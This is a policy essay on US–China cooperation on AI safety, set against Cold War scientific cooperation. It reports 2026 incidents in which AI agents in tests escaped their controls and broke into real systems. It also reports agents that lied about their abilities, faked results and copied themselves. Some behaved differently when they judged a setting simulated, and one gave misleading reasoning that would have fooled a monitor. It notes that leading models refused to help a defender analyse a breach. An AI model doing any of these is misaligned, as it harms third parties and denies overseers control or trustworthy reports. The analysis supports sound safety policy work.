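There is also little sign that joint projects made Washington too soft on Moscow. The Reagan administration was willing to let agreements lapse as punishment.

The effects on individuals are easier to trace. Some of the fusion physicists and weapons scientists who met through joint work later cooperated on arms control or on securing Russian warheads.

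## American and Chinese cooperation on AI safety so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have discussed AI at every level up to their presidents but have done very little work together. The two governments have an official dialogue and have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither has announced a joint technical project with named staff, a budget or a result. American and Chinese researchers have worked together more than their governments have, mostly by writing papers, reports and public statements.

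### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold official talks on AI. Earlier that month, both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm and that governments should work together on the risks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI and issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

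Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces this mismatch to what each government wanted. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier talks on climate change. The Americans and the Soviets also wanted different things from the 1958 exchange agreement, and it still worked. But each side got something it wanted from that agreement, while neither got much from the Geneva talks.

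The only concrete result of this period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The coordination is minimal, since each country looks after its own arsenal and cannot check the other's. It also required little change, because neither government was known to want AI to make that decision. Still, like the American locks on nuclear weapons, it concerned a danger that each side's own mistakes posed to the other.

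The Geneva talks had no second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official dialogue while incidents involving frontier AI increased. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

### The dialogue of 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These would be the first such talks under Trump, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) pointed out.

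Lower-level contacts came first. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China stand on AI safety* reports that both countries also signed the "Carolina Principles" on emerging technologies at the meeting.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the main talks on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They agreed to keep talking and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes these exchanges as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

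Xi arrived in Washington three days later. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). On 25 September, as the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed, and both lists included AI.

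The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) each contain three sentences or fewer on AI, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI and does not refer to machines that are cleverer than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list does not contain it.

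The Americans also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese promised it "in November 2026". No public report shows a separate round that month. The governments may count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as that exchange.

These texts are far vaguer than the detailed exchange agreement of 1958. They name no agency or topic, and the only date they give is for further talks.

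### What an incident channel would need

The channel is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack. A quick message explaining the accident, with technical details to help them stop the agent, could prevent a dangerous reaction. Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

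The satellite rescue system COSPAS-SARSAT shows that rivals can pass on emergency messages for decades with little other contact. But its satellites detect beacons automatically, and reporting a shipwreck embarrasses no one. With AI, a company first has to notice the incident and tell its government, which then has to admit it to a rival. Governments do not always disclose such incidents. The Soviet government, for example, did not tell WHO about the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk. The announcements of September 2026 do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or specify who would receive the report. The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe that an intrusion was accidental, which will be hard if the two countries have never shared information about smaller cases.

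In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

Their model has also been poorly insulated from political disputes. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The talks were suspended when the risk of a clash at sea was unusually high. An AI channel would be more useful if both governments agreed in advance to keep it open during a quarrel, as the Americans kept search-and-rescue cooperation open in 1980.

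Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, decide what counts as dangerous and approve further work. Both countries have the beginnings of such agencies. The US Commerce Department has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and Chinese institutions formed a network for AI safety in 2025. But a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier have led the talks.

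In the 1970s, specialist agencies such as NASA ran the science agreements. Senior economic officials can get their presidents' attention more easily than a testing laboratory can. But relying on them means a tariff dispute could hold up work on AI, particularly if the same people handle both.

### The Shenzhen summit

Nine days before the summit, Bessent gave the clearest account so far of what the dialogue might do. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would be the official talks' first technical subject. Each country would still test its own models, without joint experiments.

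Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on the security risks of AI, and for AI to remain "under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account does not mention model testing or military AI.

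American officials described more than this. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

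| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | In writing | In writing |
| A government dialogue on AI (September 2026) | In writing, as the "SI Dialogue" | In writing, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| A channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | In writing | In writing |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech before the Shenzhen summit | Absent from the summit account |
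| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Absent from the summit account |
| Humans involved in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview | Only the general line that AI should stay under human control |

If Bessent's version is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima one, because armies already use AI for many purposes besides nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is much weaker. Xi's statement about human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. The wording is also vague, since a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or by approving a long list of targets in the morning and leaving the rest to software. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

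The two presidents also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin of Russia that day. It repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks without setting a timetable, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists their other areas of agreement as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. AI is not on that list, although the link between AI and nuclear weapons was the one subject on which the United States and China had already made matching statements.

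### Researchers and unofficial talks

Scientists and former officials kept meeting while the governments did not. Diplomats call a meeting "Track II" if all the participants are unofficial, and "Track 1.5" if serving officials also take part. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In August 2026, Chinese agencies and think tanks met Americans, including members of the Asia Society, in Beijing for the third "China–US Track 1.5 Dialogue", a series that began in 2023. AI was on the agenda along with trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

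The best-known meetings among scientists are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their leading figures include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Shanghai they called on developers to show that their systems were safe before releasing them, and on governments to agree on red lines that others could verify.

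These statements are more specific than anything the governments have signed, but they are also much easier to sign, because a professor who endorses a red line does not have to enforce it. The meetings probably matter more for the contacts they create than for the statements. Joint work created such contacts for some fusion physicists and weapons scientists during the Cold War, but it is too early to know whether AI researchers will have a similar opportunity.

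The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is closer to collaboration. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley meeting to review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how to reduce the risks. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, including China and the United States. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua, were among the report's senior advisers.

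The United States stepped back from the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. TIME reported that it declined to back the report, while China did, although many researchers at American institutions still worked on it. The report summarises existing research and involves no new experiments, so contributors don't have to share models or secrets. This makes it well suited to cooperation between rivals, but such cooperation doesn't show whether they could share anything more sensitive.

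Co-authored papers are the most common form of direct collaboration. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2023 found that American and Chinese institutions wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than any other pair of countries, about two and a half times as many as the next pair, Britain and China. The yearly number roughly quadrupled, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. This is good evidence that scientists in the two countries know how to work together. But the figures cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, and end before the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how much the scientists collaborate on safety today.

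Joint papers can also make collaboration look more deliberate than it is. Many probably come from Chinese scientists who trained in the United States and kept working with former colleagues. These papers are therefore inexpensive to produce and hard for governments to stop entirely, as Sabin's letters to Chumakov were, but they depend on students and scientists being able to move between the two countries.

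### Chips, security rules and companies

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls play a similar role to CoCom's lists in the Cold War, except that the restricted goods are the main tool of AI research. A Chinese laboratory short of chips has less computing power for both safety experiments and building models. The controls also give Beijing a complaint to raise at every meeting on AI, as it did in Geneva. Washington added more curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit, and analysts told CNA that these could strain the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

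Controls may soon cover models too. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, and that Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to the country's most capable models. American testers can currently inspect open-weight models without Chinese cooperation. The Commerce Department's AI centre did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published the results in September 2025. If China curbs access, American testers could need permission.

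Research security rules limit what scientists can do with public money. When the United States and China renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research, and the State Department said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. That category includes AI, so the most obvious legal framework for a joint safety project is probably unavailable. Individual scientists also have reasons to be cautious. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage, which critics said treated researchers with ordinary academic ties to China as suspects. American scientists invited by the Soviets in the 1950s had feared a similar stigma.

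Some of the suspicion is about theft of the AI companies' most valuable property. In a White House memorandum written before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump still agreed to the dialogue, but the accusation would make it harder to let Chinese engineers test an unreleased American model, even for a narrow safety purpose.

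The governments could not offer such access by themselves anyway. In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned the spacecraft and ran the vaccination campaigns, and when Nixon and Kosygin agreed on a docking, NASA had to carry it out. Private companies build frontier AI. They hold the models and the test results, and they employ most of the people who understand them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. If officials exchanged testing methods, the exchange would depend on what the companies had told them, and a company might fear that its rivals would learn something useful.

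American and Chinese companies have occasionally made the same promises. In May 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in a set of commitments that included publishing plans for managing severe risks. This is coordination, since each company writes and applies its own plan. Testing one another's models is harder, even within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in 2025, but *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the two companies only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models.

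## How frontier AI safety research compares

In July 2026 American AI companies began to disclose that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Until then, most warnings about AI had concerned future harm, whereas polio had paralysed thousands of children in both superpowers before their scientists cooperated. The incidents are therefore the best evidence so far on whether the United States and China face a danger that both can see.

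### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and set up controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models ran as agents, able to act on a computer without a person approving each step. Agents that should have worked separately found ways to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and searched other organisations' systems for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including open-source ones, to reach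 similar capabilities soon.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real systems, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). It found a fourth in August. Each time, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Meta has reported that its models broke into real systems too.

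Chinese models have behaved in similar ways in tests. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes agents built on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that made false claims about their abilities in order to win a simulated business tender, and did so again when told to retry. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Reuters review behind that article covered 200 documents and also found agents that faked results and copied themselves. According to an American security firm cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment.

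A simulated tender is much weaker evidence than a break-in at a real company. Chinese models may be less capable of such attacks, or Chinese companies may disclose less. Still, the tests suggest that misbehavior is not limited to American models.

The two governments have drawn different conclusions. China first issued its AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official guidelines, in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. In the third, published in September 2026, officials warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asked whether it could exceed human control. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected statements that suited its case in *Promising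 Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but they include a speech in which Xi Jinping himself called for measures "to forestall loss of control".

Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". On this view, the danger is real but belongs to whoever is ahead, so it is hardly a shared threat. The Hugging Face break-in would not have changed Xu's mind, since an American company's agents had attacked another American company. An accident that began in one country and did harm in the other would test his view more clearly.

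### Safety research that makes models more capable

A vaccine against polio did nothing to improve Soviet missiles. Some AI safety methods, however, have made models better at almost everything. The standard example of this capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. A model gives several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
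2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the first model until its answers score highly with the second.

People tend to prefer answers that are polite, honest and harmless, as well as correct, clear and relevant, so the method makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Nobody could have shared the method for its safety benefits without also sharing a way to make models more useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of its earlier model GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new model also made things up less often.

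Testing can have the same effect. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to get the best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. The technique was useful for testing, and developers later built it into some of their products.

Safety research can also increase risk without making any model more capable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races in which spending on safety leads developers to release less mature systems sooner. The same logic underlies the objection that good locks let governments deploy more nuclear weapons. Neither argument shows that safety work does more harm than good, because the result depends on how much more risk people take once they feel safer.

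### Four risks in four areas

Spillover is one reason Bucknall and colleagues examined AI safety research area by area. They consider four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival. The work might advance AI in general, help the rival more than the country itself, expose secrets, or give the rival a way to do harm. The difference between the first two matters because a country in the lead may already use a method that its rival lacks. If both countries learn something new, the gap between them stays about the same, but if only the rival does, the gap shrinks.

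They consider these risks in four areas. *Verification* means ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used. *Protocols* are agreed procedures and standards. *Infrastructure* means the shared computers and software that safety researchers need, and *evaluations* are tests of what models can do and how they behave.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
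| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms a specific claim instead of exploring a system. Checking a developer's statement that its model learned from one particular dataset reveals much less than asking what data the model learned from could, and both sides can agree in advance on what they will check. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owner protects it, and a partner might build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public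 and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols do even better because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. The main danger is that governments or companies will push for standards that suit themselves.

Shared computers, by contrast, can train any kind of model, and a test of a model's hacking skill may draw on knowledge a government wants to keep secret.

These ratings are reasoned judgements. Nobody ran an experiment or measured what a rival gained from past projects, and no entry in the table is higher than "moderate". All 22 authors worked at American, British, Canadian or French institutions, and a Chinese official might worry more about foreign inspectors than they did. They assessed only the risks and left the benefits for later research. Protocols may look safest partly because working on them together involves sharing so little.

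The events of summer 2026 seem to weaken Bucknall and colleagues' judgement that a rival with access to a model during joint tests was unlikely to do harm completely undetected. From mid-May, AI agents at OpenAI were leaving each other messages in the company's own systems. One team noticed some of this later that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. A skilled human intruder might have gone unnoticed for as long.

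*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international scientific meeting, adopts much of this reasoning. It lists some verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas of mutual interest. It cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it shows that their view has spread among researchers but does not independently confirm it.

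### The six conditions applied to AI

**Low military value or a narrow interface.** Frontier models clearly fail this condition. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence analysis, targeting, and command and control among AI's military uses, and one general-purpose model might help with all of them. But safety partners do not have to exchange models. A shared definition of an incident reveals little about how to build a better system, just as the docking ring on Apollo and Soyuz revealed little about rockets.

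China could offer the United States some things it lacks. After the break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse the data. Leading American models had refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Chinese researchers could also help test how safely models behave in Chinese. But Hugging Face needed no agreement with China to use an open model, and Americans working without foreign co-authors do most AI safety research, so American officials could reasonably expect to give more than they got. They might accept this because a safer rival is valuable in itself, which is why earlier officials told Moscow about nuclear locks.

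China could gain recognition as an equal by cooperating with the United States on AI safety, as the Soviet Union did from Apollo–Soyuz. Thorbecke, in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), thinks China published its latest safety framework in English with Western readers in mind. Trump's reason to cooperate is less obvious. He has repeatedly said that the country leading in AI "wins" and has argued that regulation would help China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). There are doubts in Beijing too. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Neither country seems to need the other's money, which was the main reason to build ITER together.

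Singapore already acts as a neutral host, bringing together scientists from many countries and publishing what they agree on. WHO did much more for smallpox because it could test both Soviet and American vaccine and reject bad batches. A scientific meeting has no such power over AI models. To have it, a host would need access to the models, which companies and governments would probably resist.

Rutgers University–Camden's *Bridging Borders*, a summary of the study of Apollo–Soyuz by Fewer and colleagues, recommends informal meetings to people who now work across political divides, including in AI. This is sensible advice for building trust, but it is riskier than it was in 1973. An engineer could not explain how to build a rocket over dinner, but a researcher could easily share a method for getting more out of an AI model, such as telling it to "think step by step". AI researchers may therefore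 need clearer rules than the astronauts did about discussing at least this kind of method.

**Visible results.** Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour as serious as the incidents. When the company later recreated part of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Because they were right, the result is weak evidence of what they would do in a real system. One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools would also have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning was misleading. If a developer cannot reliably tell whether its own model is safe, a rival government has even less chance of doing so. Simpler claims, such as how many chips a building contains, are much easier to check.

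### Three possible projects

How well AI safety research meets the conditions depends heavily on the project. The table gives rough judgements for three of them.

| | Common format for incident reports | Check on computing power used in training | Joint tests for help with biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value or a narrow interface | Yes, if reports leave out how the agent got in | Mostly | No |
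| Something the other side lacks | Yes, its own incidents | Yes, access to its own data centres | Partly |
| A gain for each government | Modest | Large only if there is a limit to enforce | Yes, if the tests prevent an attack |
| A neutral host | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Room for specialists | Yes | Partly | Very little |
| Visible results | Partly | Yes, if the method works | Partly |
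| Closest Cold War case | Smallpox case reports | Measurements of nuclear tests in 1988 | Pellet fusion |

### A common format for incident reports

A standard report might state what an agent did, which kinds of systems it affected, when someone first noticed, and whether it was still running. The two countries would first have to settle the questions their September announcements left open, such as what counts as an incident.

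Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that disease surveillance is a better template for such plans than the Washington–Moscow hotline, against which people wrongly judge them. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, which keep them in known places under a chain of command, while AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang's template makes the smallpox campaign a good match. The campaign also needed reports from people who had reasons to keep quiet, and at first only a tiny share of cases was reported.

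A good format would let people report an incident before they understood it and correct the report later. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. If the victim had been Chinese, the American government could not have sent a useful warning before then, because OpenAI did not know it was responsible. Anthropic changed its mind between July and September, which shows that the first explanation may also be wrong.

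The reports would be fairly safe to share if they described the damage and left out the technical details of the attack. Those details would help the victim most, but until someone fixed the vulnerability, they would also help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. This project comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Its main weakness is that neither country could count the incidents the other had hidden.

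### Confirming how much computing power a training run used

Computing power is a rough guide to how capable a new model might be, so a future agreement could limit it or require notice above a threshold. The calculation itself is simple. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips averaged 40 percent of full speed:

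20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Checking the inputs is the hard part. If the company also used 10,000 similar chips at an undeclared site, the true total would be 50% higher than the declared one, and an inspector at the declared site would see nothing wrong. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking inputs securely are at an early stage. Devices attached to the chips would have to resist tampering, and spot checks on chip shipments could be a backup.

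In 1988 American and Soviet scientists faced a similar problem when they measured each other's nuclear tests. To check a treaty limit on the size of explosions, they had to measure the blast but did not need to see how the bomb worked. An AI inspector could likewise measure computing power without seeing the model. But a training run is easier to hide than a large explosion, which shakes the ground far away. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, according to one of the works in Hatz's review.

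Governments also have little reason to use such a method until they have agreed on something to verify. Researchers could still develop it together beforehand, since it would probably take years to get right and each side would be more likely to trust a tool it had helped to build.

### Joint tests for help with biological weapons

Both governments have good reason to want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since an epidemic would threaten both countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse as one of seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

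In one kind of test, specialists compare how far volunteers get with a model's help with how far others get using only ordinary sources. To write and mark the test, the specialists must know which steps are hardest, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good measure of a dangerous ability could guide someone who wanted to build a model with it. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the treaty banning such weapons, so a partner's public promises would offer little reassurance.

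Pellet fusion is the closest Cold War parallel to frontier AI safety research. Specialists in a joint biological test would be in much the same position as Leonid Rudakov's American hosts, who could not freely discuss what he told them. Full collaboration therefore looks unrealistic for now.

Coordination might work, with each country testing its own models and telling the other in general terms how it did so, but not exchanging questions or detailed results. Chinese and Western practice may already be moving closer together. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations had converged with American and British ones, although Chinese developers had not yet adopted tests for dangerous capabilities systematically. Early experiments also suggest that testers can run an evaluation without revealing its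 questions. This would protect the test, but each country would still have to decide whether to trust its partner.

### Copying, ownership and speed

Of everything shared in the Cold War projects, Sabin's virus strains came closest to AI models in how easily people could copy them, but the strains were nearly harmless, and the Soviets still had to turn them into vaccine. A trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost, although running a large model takes expensive chips. A mistake in sharing a model would therefore be harder to contain than almost any mistake in those projects.

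Easy copying has advantages too. A company could give a safety method to every developer in the world by publishing it, whereas the Soviet Union had to manufacture every dose of smallpox vaccine it gave away. Copying also weakens the case for secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime atomic bomb project, and that AI developers should expect rivals to stay close behind them as well.

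Because the AI companies are privately owned, governments relied on them for much of what they know about the 2026 incidents. The Cold War projects did not have this extra step. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, study its records and speak to staff about confidential matters for an initial eight weeks. METR and another American group, Redwood Research, also investigated the OpenAI incident. Companies can evidently open sensitive records to outsiders they trust, but offering the same access to investigators from a rival country would be much harder.

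AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Almost five years passed between the first docking talks in Moscow and the Apollo–Soyuz flight. In one of the tests Anthropic built after its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic published both figures within two months of disclosing the first incidents. A joint study of one model could be out of date before the two governments agreed on who should take part. Formats and measuring methods should last longer because they do not depend on a particular model. Boris Petrov rejected NASA's first docking adapter for a similar reason.

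### Arguments over the comparison

Many researchers doubt that Cold War history can tell us much about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and collected the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is hard to detect and monitor, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. People also don't agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

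Similar objections apply to treating AI like climate change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds useful lessons in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, but notes that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of organisations and affects competition more immediately.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two subjects differ greatly. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. If a nuclear policy would not work for AI, finding out why is also a lesson. This is fair, but by this standard almost any comparison is useful, since both a match and a mismatch count in its favour. Policymakers need a higher standard when they use a precedent to argue that something will work.

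Some writers who draw on this history make limited claims. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons from past security agreements for designing new ones. Lonergan compares the current American and Chinese talks to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less likely to misread each other. She points out that the talks include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of power in AI. They look like a failure if judged as arms control, but they are at least a start on confidence-building.

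Most of the objections also concern nuclear weapons and the treaties that control them, and apply less well to vaccines, docking rings or distress signals. Even Yang, who rejects the hotline as a template, recommends something close to what WHO did during the Cold War. Private ownership and speed are more serious problems because they set AI apart from nearly all the cases.

One of the most useful warnings in Hatz's review is the failure of a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development in cooperation with China and urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The state-run newspaper *Global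 Times* called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". Amodei may have had good reasons for both proposals, but a rival that is behind will probably judge a safety plan partly by whether the plan would keep it behind.
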